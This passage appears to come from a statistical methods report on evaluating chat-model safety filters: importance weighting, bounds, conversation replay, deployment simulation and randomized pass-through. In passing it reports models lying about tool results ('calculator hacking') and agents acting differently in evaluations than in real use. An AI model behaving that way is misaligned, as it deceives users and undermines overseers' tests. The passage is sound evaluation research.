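Marginalized importance weighting addresses the curse of horizon but does not address structural gaps. It assumes that a short summary of the conversation, called the state, contains everything in the history that matters for what happens next. The 2018 paper *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* introduced the idea of weighting by how often the regime would visit each state instead of by whole histories.

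Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, developed a version for processes with a fixed number of steps. For an outcome recorded at the end of the conversation, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\hat d^{\,g}_T(S_{iT})}{\hat d^{\,p}_T(S_{iT})}\;\frac{g_T(A_{iT}\mid S_{iT})}{p_T(A_{iT}\mid S_{iT})}\;Y_i$$

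where $S_{iT}$ is the state at the last turn, $\hat d^{\,p}_T$ is how often it occurs in the log, and $\hat d^{\,g}_T$ is how often it would occur under the regime. The analyst works out the latter one turn at a time:

$$\hat d^{\,g}_{t+1}(s')=\sum_{s}\hat d^{\,g}_t(s)\,\frac{1}{n_t(s)}\sum_{i:\,S_{it}=s}\frac{g_t(A_{it}\mid s)}{p_t(A_{it}\mid s)}\,\mathbf 1\{S_{i,t+1}=s'\}$$

Here $n_t(s)$ is the number of logged conversations in state $s$ at turn $t$. Each step uses a single ratio, so no product of ratios accumulates across steps.

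In the original two-turn example, the state can be the risk of the second message. High-risk messages make up 45% of the log and would make up 60% without a filter, so a high-risk pass has a weight of $(0.60/0.45)\times(1/0.1)=13.3$ instead of 20. The estimate is still 28%, but it uses all 4,500 high-risk passes instead of the 3,000 that followed an unfiltered first turn.

The gain is much larger in long conversations. If each answer in a million risky ten-turn conversations has a 5% chance of going unfiltered, almost certainly no conversation is unfiltered throughout, but about 50,000 answers are unfiltered at each turn. Xie and colleagues prove that, when the only outcome comes at the end, the data needed grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps, not exponentially.

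The assumption can fail when users remember earlier refusals. In the earlier variation with determined users, a high-risk second message that passes leads to harm 40% of the time after a passed first answer and 50% after a filtered one. If the state contains only the risk of the latest message, the two groups are pooled at a harm rate of 43.3%. The estimated harm rates are then 30% for never filtering and 20% for filtering only the first turn, while the true rates are 28% and 22%. Filtering the first turn therefore appears to reduce harm by 10 percentage points instead of 6.

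Adding earlier refusals to the state fixes this case. But a user may also remember the wording of a refusal, or which rephrasing worked, and every addition makes states rarer. Jiang and Xie note that if the state is the whole history, the ratio of state frequencies becomes the original long product. As a compromise, the state for a ten-turn log might record which of two risk levels applies, the number of refusals so far and which of two models is answering. This gives at most 40 states at the last turn. The state must also include whatever determined the filter's action.

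The method can't help with a state that never occurs in the log. Xie and colleagues assume that every state the regime could reach at a given turn also occurs in the log at that turn. When a state is missing, their estimator sets its ratio to zero, which counts the missing cases as free of harm. For example, if a filter blocks every set of dangerous instructions, no logged user has ever received one, so the log has no record of what such users would write next. The same problem arises when a state occurs in the log but no answer was let through from it, as in the two-turn gap.

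### Worst-case bounds

Instead of predicting the missing harm rate, the analyst can let it take every possible value. Call it $\theta$. If neither turn has a filter, 40% of second messages are low-risk and lead to harm 10% of the time, and 60% are high-risk and lead to harm at the rate $\theta$. So

$$E[Y(0,0)]=0.4\times0.1+0.6\,\theta=0.04+0.6\,\theta$$

Since $\theta$ is a rate between 0 and 1, harm without a filter lies between 0.04 and 0.64. These bounds require only consistency, exchangeability and an outcome with known limits. Their width is 0.6, the share of conversations that would reach the gap. A larger log makes the endpoints more precise but doesn't narrow the bounds.

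Always filtering leads to harm in 6.5% of conversations, so these bounds don't show whether the filter helps. It helps if $\theta$ exceeds $(0.065-0.04)/0.6$, or about 4.2%. When the filter fires in high-risk conversations, 10% of them end in harm. If passing the answer leads to harm at least as often as blocking it, then $\theta$ is at least 10%, harm without a filter is between 10% and 64%, and the filter prevents at least 3.5 points of harm. That assumption is plausible when the user asks for dangerous instructions, but less so when the user is in distress, because a refusal might make the distress worse.

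Bounds are more useful when the gap is small. Suppose a filter has blocked everything scoring above 0.80, and the developer wants to raise the second-turn threshold to 0.85. If one in ten high-risk second messages scores between 0.80 and 0.85, the change affects 4.5% of all conversations. Blocked answers in this band currently add 0.45 percentage points to the overall harm rate. If the filter let them through, they would add between 0 and 4.5 points, so the overall rate would change by between −0.45 and +4.05 points. At the harm rates in the example, the true change is +1.35 points.

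Susmann and colleagues derive such bounds for a single decision, with a width equal to the share of cases that lack support for either action. Earlier worst-case bounds, which Manski and Robins derived independently, also allowed for unrecorded confounding and so could never rule out a zero effect. The newer bounds can exclude zero if the unsupported group is small compared with the effect in the remaining cases.

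Susmann and colleagues also let the analyst treat very small propensities as zero, which replaces noisy estimates with wider but more stable bounds. Whether this helps depends on how rare the examples are. With a pass chance of 0.001, the 95% confidence interval for harm without a filter is about 17% to 39%, which is narrower than the bounds of 4% to 64%. With a pass chance of 0.00001, the point estimate is useless, but the bounds are unchanged.

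Bounds for repeated decisions should use the data up to the point where support ends. Every conversation in the example might lead to a high-risk message, so treating them all as unsupported from the start would give bounds of 0% to 100%. Turn-by-turn bounds can still be wide when conversations are long. If one in ten of the conversations that are still supported reaches an unsupported message at each turn, about 65% of all conversations will have reached one after ten turns.

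*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) chooses between regimes by comparing the worst cases within their bounds. In a synthetic example, the resulting ranking differed from the ranking by point estimates. If the outcome measures only harm, this criterion strongly favors filtering, so a developer would also need to count refused harmless requests.

### Limiting how fast harm can change

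Worst-case bounds allow a message scoring 0.81 to be harmless and one scoring 0.82 to be certain to cause harm. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, rule out such jumps by assuming that similar cases have similar average outcomes. Their method is for a single decision. For one action $a$, they split its contribution to the average outcome into a supported and an unsupported part:

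$$E\big[Y(a)\,g(a\mid H)\,\mathbf 1\{p(a\mid H)>0\}\big]+E\big[Y(a)\,g(a\mid H)\,\mathbf 1\{p(a\mid H)=0\}\big]$$

Weighting estimates the first part. For the second, they assume that the average outcome $m$ changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance $d$ between cases. Every supported case $j$ then limits the outcome of an unsupported case $i$:

$$\max_{j}\{\hat m(h_j)-\lambda\,d(h_i,h_j)\}\;\le\;m(h_i)\;\le\;\min_{j}\{\hat m(h_j)+\lambda\,d(h_i,h_j)\}$$

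The analyst also keeps these limits between 0 and 1. Suppose passed answers with a score of 0.80 end in harm 30% of the time and $\lambda$ is 2, so a difference of 0.1 in the score can change the harm rate by at most 20 percentage points. At a score of 0.85 the harm rate must be between 20% and 40%, and at 0.95 between 0% and 60%. As $\lambda$ grows, the bounds widen until they match the worst case.

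Khan and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets in which they removed support artificially. The first has 1,299 records of yeast proteins in four classes. The action was to guess the class, and the outcome was whether the guess was right. One policy drew guesses from the probabilities of a fitted model. The logging policy did the same but never guessed a class whose probability was below 5%. With $\lambda=5$, the bounds contained the true value, give or take 0.01, in 71% of samples of 1,000 and 98% of samples of 10,000. Worst-case bounds did so in 75% and 99%.

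Smaller limits failed in large samples. With $\lambda=1$, the bounds almost never worked in samples of 2,000 or more, because the fitted outcomes changed faster than the limit allowed and no valid bounds existed. With $\lambda=2$, they worked in 86% of samples of 5,000 but only 10% of samples of 10,000. Data can therefore show that a limit is too strict, but this may take a large sample.

The second test used an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in 2009, when the site chose its featured article at random. Khan and colleagues kept 10,086 visits that fit a more selective policy, which showed some users only the articles likely to do well. They then evaluated policies that were selective for fewer users, which left between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits without support. With $\lambda=1$, the bounds were 91.5% narrower than the worst-case bounds for the smallest gap and 73.5% narrower for the largest.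 A check against the original random data showed that predictions from the outcome model alone overestimated the click rate. The bounds with larger limits always overlapped the confidence interval for the true rate, though sometimes only slightly.

These bounds came without confidence intervals. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) provide confidence intervals in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* for policies that shift a continuous treatment, which could include a randomly varied threshold. Their analysis of pesticide exposure among women in California and one that assumed positivity reached different conclusions about whether a change in exposure with little support in the data would affect the risk of high blood pressure.

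### What makes two conversations similar?

Khan and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the subject to choose the distance, and warn that in a space with many dimensions most cases are far apart, which makes the bounds loose. Text has this problem, and texts with very different meanings can also be too close together. A question about storing a chemical safely and one about making it explode may share nearly all their words, so a distance based on wording would need a very large $\lambda$ to allow for the difference.

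Distance in the filter's risk score seems more relevant, but the developer built the filter to separate cases at the point where harm becomes likely. Harm may well rise faster above the threshold than below it, and the slope can be estimated from the log only below it. If the score were exactly the probability of harm after a passed answer, $\lambda=1$ would hold automatically, but checking this above the threshold would require passed answers there, which the log lacks.

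The two-turn example shows how a limit that seems reasonable can be wrong. Among filtered conversations, harm is 5% after low-risk messages and 10% after high-risk ones. An analyst might conclude that one step in risk changes harm by 5 points and use that as the limit for passed answers.

| Assumption about high-risk messages that pass | Harm rate with no filter (truth 28%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4% to 64% |
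| At least as harmful as when filtered | 10% to 64% |
| Within 5 points of low-risk messages that pass | 7% to 13% |
| Within 30 points of low-risk messages that pass | 4% to 28% |

The 5-point limit gives the narrowest bounds, but they exclude the true value. The limit has to be at least 30 points for the bounds to include it, and the log contains no evidence for choosing that number.

Khan and colleagues suggest deciding what a policy has to achieve and then working out how smooth outcomes would have to be to guarantee it, instead of committing to one value of $\lambda$. If a developer would accept a new threshold of 0.85 as long as no more than 45% of the newly passed answers led to harm, and the rate at 0.80 is 30%, then $\lambda$ can be as high as 3. Reviewers who know the subject can debate whether harm could rise by 15 points between 0.80 and 0.85.

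Developers can also use past changes to the filter to test a proposed $\lambda$. Cao suggests predicting outcomes for cases that lacked support at first but gained it later, then comparing the predictions with what happened. If a developer had once raised the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80, they could use the answers that started to pass to check whether $\lambda$ was too small for that band, but not whether it is large enough for the next one.

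### Choosing what to report

A sensible rule is to calculate the worst-case bounds first and report a single modeled number only if it passes further checks. If the developer would make the same decision at both ends of the bounds, the bounds are enough. In the example above, raising the threshold to 0.85 increases harm by at most 4.05 points, so a developer willing to accept an increase of 5 points could raise it without a modeled estimate.

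If the two ends of the bounds lead to different decisions, the analyst should find the harm rate among the missing cases at which the decision would change. Evidence from outside the log may show that the true rate is clearly above or below that threshold. In the two-turn example, the threshold for whether the filter prevents any harm is 4.2%, and fairly weak evidence could settle that question. It would take much stronger evidence to tell whether the filter lowers the harm rate by 5 percentage points or 50.

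A modeled point estimate is worth reporting when the log has enough relevant passes to hold some out for testing the model. That may be possible for a near-violation. In a structural gap, the test has to use new or external data on the same kind of case, and the bounds should appear next to the estimate. If no such test exists and the bounds are too wide to settle the question, the analyst should give no point estimate. For removing the filter in the example, the analyst would then report that 60% of conversations would reach a kind of case that has no recorded outcomes, and that the harm rate could be anywhere from 4% to 64%.

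## Re-running logged conversations under a different intervention

A developer can estimate how a chat model would have behaved under a different intervention by replaying a logged conversation. In a replay, the developer restarts the model from any logged point with the same text and otherwise the same settings, but turns the filter off or changes the steering. The developer can then grade the new answer without sending it to anyone. In the two-turn example, a replay could show how the model would have answered the high-risk messages that the filter always blocked, which the log alone can't show.

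### What a replay can fill in

A replay study takes five steps:

1. Sample logged turns at random and keep each conversation up to and including the user's message. This part is the prefix.
2. Restore whatever else the model had at that moment, such as its version, its hidden instructions, notes about the user and the results of web searches.
3. Change the intervention and generate a new answer.
4. Grade the new answer with the same grader and rules as live answers.
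5. As a check, replay some turns with nothing changed and see whether the grades match those in the log.

A replay produces the model's next response, but not the user's next message or evidence of whether anyone came to harm. Replaying the last turn is enough if the outcome is whether the model gave dangerous instructions at that turn. But if the outcome is a reviewer's judgment of whether the conversation ended in harm, as in the two-turn example, the analyst still has to assume something about what people do with the answers.

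When a filter decides what to block by reading the draft answer, replaying only the blocked conversations can underestimate how often answers would be dangerous without the filter. Suppose half of the drafts for some message are dangerous and the filter blocks exactly those. Without the filter, half of the answers would be dangerous. But replaying the blocked conversations produces new drafts, only half of which are dangerous, and combining these with the logged answers that passed gives a rate of 25%. Analysts can avoid this error by using the stored drafts or by replaying every conversation.

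Developers already grade answers with safeguards off. OpenAI did so for GPT-5.6 on its Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations based on production data. But it built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't estimate how often the model would err in ordinary use. Estimating that requires a representative sample of prefixes.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

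The largest test of replay on representative conversations also comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took random user messages from ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after each message, and had the new model write the next answer. A grading model then checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about the results of a tool. After the release, the same grader scored real conversations with the new model.

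The study used about 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release. It revised them after the release because it had improved the simulation, but no one on the team had looked at the outcomes yet.

The simulation was compared with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's test sets of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which cover only disallowed content. Among disallowed-content rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed the tests and so they predicted no change.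 The gap was narrower when smaller changes were included, with the simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. Across all tracked categories, including deception and other misaligned behavior, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of changes by a factor of at least 1.5.

Assuming that each rate would stay where it was under the previous model predicted the actual rates for GPT-5.4 about as well as the simulation did, with far less computation. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better ($p=0.66$). Many rates had barely changed. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. If the same pattern holds for filters, replay is most useful for large changes, such as removing a filter, because the harm rate in the log is then a poor guide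 to the new rate.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 answers under GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but it rose to 35.2.

To find out where such errors came from, they ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment as well as on those from GPT-5.2. Let $r(X\to Y)$ be the rate of misbehavior when model $X$ answers prefixes from the deployment of model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be the real rate for $X$. The forecast error is then the product of two ratios:

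$$\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X)}=\frac{r(X\to Y)}{r(X\to X)}\times\frac{r(X\to X)}{r(X)}$$

The first ratio is the prefix error, which arises because people had different conversations with the old model. The second is the environment error, which compares a model's replayed answers with its live answers in the same deployment. Apart from chance, any difference between them must come from the replay itself, such as a tool that behaves differently. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating the replayed answers with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT. They have since fixed this mismatch.

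A developer who changes only the filter can measure the environment error in advance, as in the fifth step above, because the model is already live. This check covers only answers that passed the existing filter, so the error could be larger on the kinds of message that never passed.

None of these experiments tested a filter regime. Williams and colleagues changed the model, replayed one answer at a time and graded that answer rather than what happened to the user. They report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts in early experiments. This result is less reassuring for filters, because a filter's benefit may come entirely through later messages, as with the first filter in the two-turn example.

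### Realistic tests, tools and rare events

Real prefixes are useful because they rarely look like a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

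This matters because models can behave differently in tests, and sometimes worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real situations. All six models made the right decision less often in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it the evaluation's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially in opposite directions. A developer who tested unfiltered answers only on handwritten prompts could therefore overestimate the harm that a filter prevents.

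Replay is harder when the model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and each result can depend on files that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only network access. Another model, asked to tell simulated sessions from real ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

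Replay also can't reveal failures that its prefixes never trigger. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting for the oversampling, which is again Horvitz and Thompson's survey method.

OpenAI has kept using deployment simulation. It estimated rates of disallowed content on representative traffic this way before releasing GPT-5.5, and *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) includes the method among those OpenAI currently uses.

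### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside researchers usually can't get a company's logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead used WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share these conversations in exchange for free access to ChatGPT models. Five OpenAI models each generated a new final answer for about 100,000 of the conversations, and a grader checked the answers for 19 kinds of misbehavior.

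The forecasts were rough but informative, with about 95% falling within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Williams and colleagues compared WildChat directly with recent private logs and found average errors of a factor of 2.44 and 1.75, respectively. Sheahan and Carroll found the largest errors, about 37 times as large as elsewhere, in six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of their WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so the data contain little of the long, tool-heavy use in which these problems arise.

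Both the replayed and the real answers went through OpenAI's full set of safeguards, so the forecasts describe the whole system with its filters on. Turning a filter off in the replay might have been simple, but checking the resulting forecast would have required real conversations with that filter off, which a log with a structural gap lacks.

### When the user's reaction is missing too

In the two-turn example, the gap is at the last turn, so no later message is missing. Suppose instead that the filter had fired at the first turn of every conversation. A replay shows what the first answer would have been, but the log has no reactions to it. If a share $s$ of users would then send a high-risk message, and the harm rates after the second message are as before, the harm rate with no filter is

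$$0.4s+0.1(1-s)=0.1+0.3s$$

The easiest assumption is that users would have written the same second message anyway. This sets $s$ to 30%, the rate after a filtered answer, and gives a harm rate of 19% instead of 28%. Filtering only the first turn also gives 19%, so the first filter would appear to do nothing.

Another option is to have a language model play the user. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulated users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating AI assistants. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people playing customers in 165 customer-service tasks. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated customers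 gave too much information at once and, when the agent made a mistake, changed course instead of objecting. Agents therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. Four models trained to imitate people or users scored lower, between 46.9 and 67.2.

The people in that study were acting out assigned tasks, so the results may not apply to users who are in distress or trying to get around a filter. Even so, the simulators lacked frustration and pushback, and those reactions seem especially important after a refusal. An error in $s$ directly changes the estimate. If simulated users sent a high-risk message after only 40% of unfiltered answers instead of 60%, the estimated harm rate would be 22%.

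### A learned simulator of whole trajectories

A simulator can also learn reactions from logs. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that do multi-step tasks, such as searching a shopping site and buying a product. The simulator converts each page or message the agent sees into a short list of numbers. After the agent chooses an action, a diffusion model generates the numbers for the next page by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, much as image generators do. The agent then acts on that page, and the process repeats until the simulator predicts that the task is over. A separate component predicts the score.

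The simulator was tested on question answering, science experiments, household tasks and shopping, all in text. In each of six setups, it was trained on 256 to 744 logged attempts and then used to rank agents that weren't in the log. Most of these were versions of one agent with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones. The rank correlation between predicted and real performance averaged 0.82, where 1 means a perfect ranking. Ordinary importance sampling, which multiplies probability ratios over every step as the weights here do, averaged −0.61, so its rankings tended to be backward. Normalizing the weights raised that average to 0.48.

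Five of the six setups ranked only five agents each, so the correlations are very uncertain. In one household setup, the correlation was 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to 1.00. A good ranking also doesn't show how much harm each regime would cause, and Liu and colleagues didn't assess the accuracy of the predicted scores. Those scores may be inaccurate because the simulator steers each step toward situations in which the agent under evaluation would be likely to take the simulated later actions. In reality, what happens next depends on the history and the action, not on which agent took it.

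The simulator also stays close to its training data by design. If it learned from a filter's log, it would have no examples of how users react to answers the filter always blocked.

### Weighting where possible and replaying the rest

Replay and weighting have different weaknesses, so combining them makes sense. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) proposes using weights where they are small and a model's predictions where they are large. For sequential decisions, *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes estimators that weight the early steps and model the later ones. For longer conversations, an analyst might need to alternate, as in *Combining Parametric and Nonparametric Models for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), which uses the model only where the data contain no similar step.

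In the two-turn example with a structural gap, the natural choice is to weight the first turn and replay the second. The first filter fired at random, so the log shows which messages users send after an unfiltered answer. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{supported}}W_i\,Y_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{gap}}W_{i1}\,\hat\theta_i$$

where $W_{i1}$ is the weight for the first turn alone and $\hat\theta_i$ is the predicted harm rate if the second answer had passed. If all the conversations in the gap have the same predicted rate $\hat\theta$, the estimate is $0.04+0.6\,\hat\theta$, the same expression as in the worst-case bounds.

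Without the first-turn weights, an analyst who replayed every logged second turn with the filter off would get 23.5% instead of 28%, even with a perfect prediction of harm. Adjusting for the risk of the second message gave the same result. This is what Williams and colleagues call a prefix error, but weighting removes it here because the propensities are known.

The remaining problem is $\theta$. Suppose the replays show that half of the blocked messages would have received a dangerous answer. Let $q_1$ be the chance of harm after a dangerous answer and $q_0$ the chance after a harmless one, so that $\theta=0.5\,q_1+0.5\,q_0$. Let the true values be $q_1=70\%$ and $q_0=10\%$, which match the true rate of 40%.

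| Assumption about users | Harm rate with no filter |
|---|---|
| None | 4% to 64% |
| A harmless answer leads to harm as often as a block does (10%) | 7% to 37% |
| Dangerous answers always lead to harm and harmless ones never do | 34% |
| The true chances, 70% and 10% | 28% |

Without an assumption about users, the replays don't narrow the bounds. The assumption in the second row is fairly mild, but it is enough to determine whether the filter helps, because 6.5% of conversations lead to harm when the filter is always applied. The analyst can partly check this assumption, since the log records how often users came to harm after a block. If that rate is well below 10% among users whose replayed answer was harmless, the assumption needs changing. An analyst who counts every dangerous answer as harm is implicitly making the assumption in the third row.

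These estimates can be wrong if the replay doesn't reproduce the live system. If the replayed model gave dangerous answers 21 times less often than the live one, as happened with calculator hacking, the last row would show 11% instead of 28%.

### Combinations that cancel the simulation

Some ways of combining simulation with weights don't help in a gap. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, start from the average outcome of $N$ simulated conversations and use the log to correct it. For an outcome at the end of the conversation, and leaving out their step of splitting the data, the estimate is

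$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}Y^{\text{sim}}_k+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(W_iY_i-\bar Y^{\text{sim}}_i\Big)$$

where $\bar Y^{\text{sim}}_i$ is the average over simulated conversations that start where logged conversation $i$ did. In tests on inventory management, robotics and sepsis treatment, as well as on hospital records, the method gave confidence intervals that contained the true value as often as they should and were at least as narrow as those from valid methods that used only real data.

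The guarantee requires support in the log. In the two-turn gap, the two simulated averages cancel and leave only the weighted average, so the estimate would be about 4% even with a perfect simulator. Replacing the weighted average with simulation only where support is missing avoids this, but the log then has no data to correct the simulation there, as with outcome models.

In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) used a trial of text messages that offered either home test kits for sexually transmitted infections or a visit to a walk-in clinic. They removed the women from the data, then tried to estimate the effect for a clinic where 57% of patients were women. Using the men's results for everyone overestimated the benefit of the kits, which worked better for men. Adding a simulation for women based on accurate outside information gave an estimate close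 to the full trial's, but less precise. When they reversed the direction of that information, the estimate was too high again.

Zivich and colleagues also point out that ignoring a gap amounts to simulating the missing group as if it were no different from the rest. The normalized estimate of 10% in the two-turn example ignores the gap and so makes this assumption.

A language model could supply the missing information about users. *APRIL* (Limaye, 2025) used language models to predict clinical measurements under treatments that patients didn't receive, then converted these into outcomes with known formulas. Adding these predicted outcomes to estimates from hospital records improved the estimates in most cases, but only up to a point. For $q_1$, someone would have to check such predictions against data from people who received dangerous answers.

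Even a few such people make the estimate more precise. If high-risk messages pass with probability 0.001, the log has 30 passes after an unfiltered first turn, about 15 of them with dangerous answers. The analyst can estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from these 30 and the share of dangerous answers from thousands of replays. This reduces the standard error of the no-filter estimate from 5.5 points to about 4.3. If the log has no passes, the developer has to get $q_1$ from another source or let some real answers through.

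## Collecting the missing cases by design

The most direct way to fill a gap is pass-through, in which a developer withholds the usual intervention from a small random share of cases, such as by letting through a few that a filter would normally block. Pass-through restores positivity, and because the developer sets the probabilities, the analyst doesn't have to estimate them.

### Pass-through at Stripe

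In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Michael Manapat gives the example of a model that scores payments from 0 to 100 and blocks those above 50. A new model trained a year later did much worse in validation because the first model had blocked most of the fraud that the second needed to learn from. In the abstract of an earlier talk with the same title, Manapat says that a model trained on the payments that got through will be biased toward the kinds of fraud that its predecessor missed.

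The first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments that the model would have blocked. Manapat illustrates the calculation with made-up numbers. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above the blocking threshold of 50, so 5,000 of them go through, and 4,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 4,000 represents 20 payments, which gives an estimate of 80,000 fraudulent payments above the threshold. A further 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below it, so the model catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%.

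Letting through a flat 5% is wasteful if nearly every payment with a score of 100 is fraudulent, because the company loses money on those payments and learns little. The better version lowered the probability as the score rose, to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at a score of 100. For each payment, the log records the score, the probability of allowing it, the original decision and the final one. The analyst weights each allowed payment by the inverse of its probability, as in IPW, and can then use the same data to evaluate any number of new thresholds or models.

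Manapat describes two complications. First, people whose cards are declined try again, so single payments aren't independent, and it may be better to allow or block a whole checkout session. Second, the estimates covered a rolling 90-day window and changed sharply whenever a payment with a score of 100 entered or left it, because a single such payment could have a weight of 10,000.

How steeply the probability should fall depends on the question. Suppose the developer of a safety filter wants the most precise estimate of harm without the filter, for a fixed total cost. Let $m(s)$ be the harm rate among passed answers with score $s$, and $c(s)$ the cost of passing one. If passes are rare and the analysis groups conversations by score, the best pass probability is proportional to

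$$\sqrt{\frac{m(s)\,\{1-m(s)\}}{c(s)}}$$

If $c(s)$ is just the expected harm, it is proportional to $m(s)$ and the expression reduces to $\sqrt{1-m(s)}$. The pass rate at scores where 90% of passes end in harm should then be a third of the rate at scores where 10% do. A much steeper curve, such as one with a ratio of a thousandth, makes sense if the developer only wants to move the threshold a little, or if the harm at high scores is also more severe.

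### What a developer can afford to let through

Manapat imagines a risk team that deliberately lets through $10,000 of fraud a month for evaluation. Such a budget works for fraudulent payments because the loss is a known sum that someone can repay, and the cardholder usually notices and disputes the charge. A dangerous answer from a chat model could contribute to an irreversible injury, possibly to someone who has never used the product. The loss has no obvious limit, and the developer receives no equivalent of a chargeback when it happens.

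People can also exploit the randomness. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) gives this as one reason why experiments on content moderation are hard, along with the harm that unmoderated content does to others. If every blocked request has a fresh 5% chance of getting through, someone who sends the same request 14 times has about an even chance of getting an answer. Drawing once per account and keeping the result removes the benefit of retrying, although a determined person can open more accounts.

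Some interventions are much easier to randomize than others. A developer could randomize steering that adds a note about earlier signs of risk, if it doesn't know whether the note helps and both versions seem safe. It can also randomize the choice between two safeguards, such as a block and an answer from a weaker model, since both groups are protected. A third option is to filter a small random share of the answers that would normally pass. Some users lose help they would have received, but the developer learns what a stricter threshold would do. To learn what a looser threshold would do, it has to let some flagged answers reach users. Borderline requests are the natural place to start because they are often harmless.

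The developer should leave cases missing from the logs when even one dangerous answer would be unacceptable, as with requests for detailed help with a biological weapon. The developer can still grade answers to these requests without delivering them, and report bounds on the intervention's effect.

Suppose that in the two-turn example the second filter had caught every high-risk message, and the developer now passes 1% of those that follow an unfiltered first answer. In 100,000 conversations, that gives 300 passes and a standard error of 1.75 percentage points for the harm rate with no filter. Harm follows 40% of these passes, compared with 10% when the filter catches the message, so the experiment causes about 90 extra harmful endings. If the only question is whether the filter prevents any harm, the developer just needs to show that the harm rate among passes exceeds 4.2%. Thirty passes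 would probably be enough, because about 12 would end in harm, compared with one or two at a rate of 4.2%. That would reduce the extra harm to about nine cases, which may still be far too many.

### One draw per turn or one per conversation

Once a developer has chosen a pass rate, the most important decision is how often to make the random draw. For example, a filter might normally block every answer in a million risky three-turn conversations. The developer can draw separately for each answer, with a 5% chance of letting it through, or draw once at the start of each conversation, with a 5% chance of leaving the filter off throughout.

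| | Fresh draw each turn | One draw per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers let through | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Conversations with at least one such answer | 142,625 | 50,000 |
| Conversations with no filtering at all | 125 | 50,000 |
| Weight of each unfiltered conversation | 8,000 | 20 |
| Standard error of the harm rate with no filter, if it is 28% | 4.0 points | 0.2 points |

Both designs let through the same number of answers, but the second produces 400 times as many examples of the sequence that removing the filter would create. With ten turns, the second design would still produce 50,000 examples, while fresh draws would almost certainly produce none. Manapat's advice to allow or block whole sessions leads to the second design.

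The disadvantage is that 50,000 conversations have no protection at any turn. This allows harms that may need several unfiltered answers, such as when a user assembles instructions piece by piece. The design also produces only two sequences, so the analyst can't tell which turn mattered.

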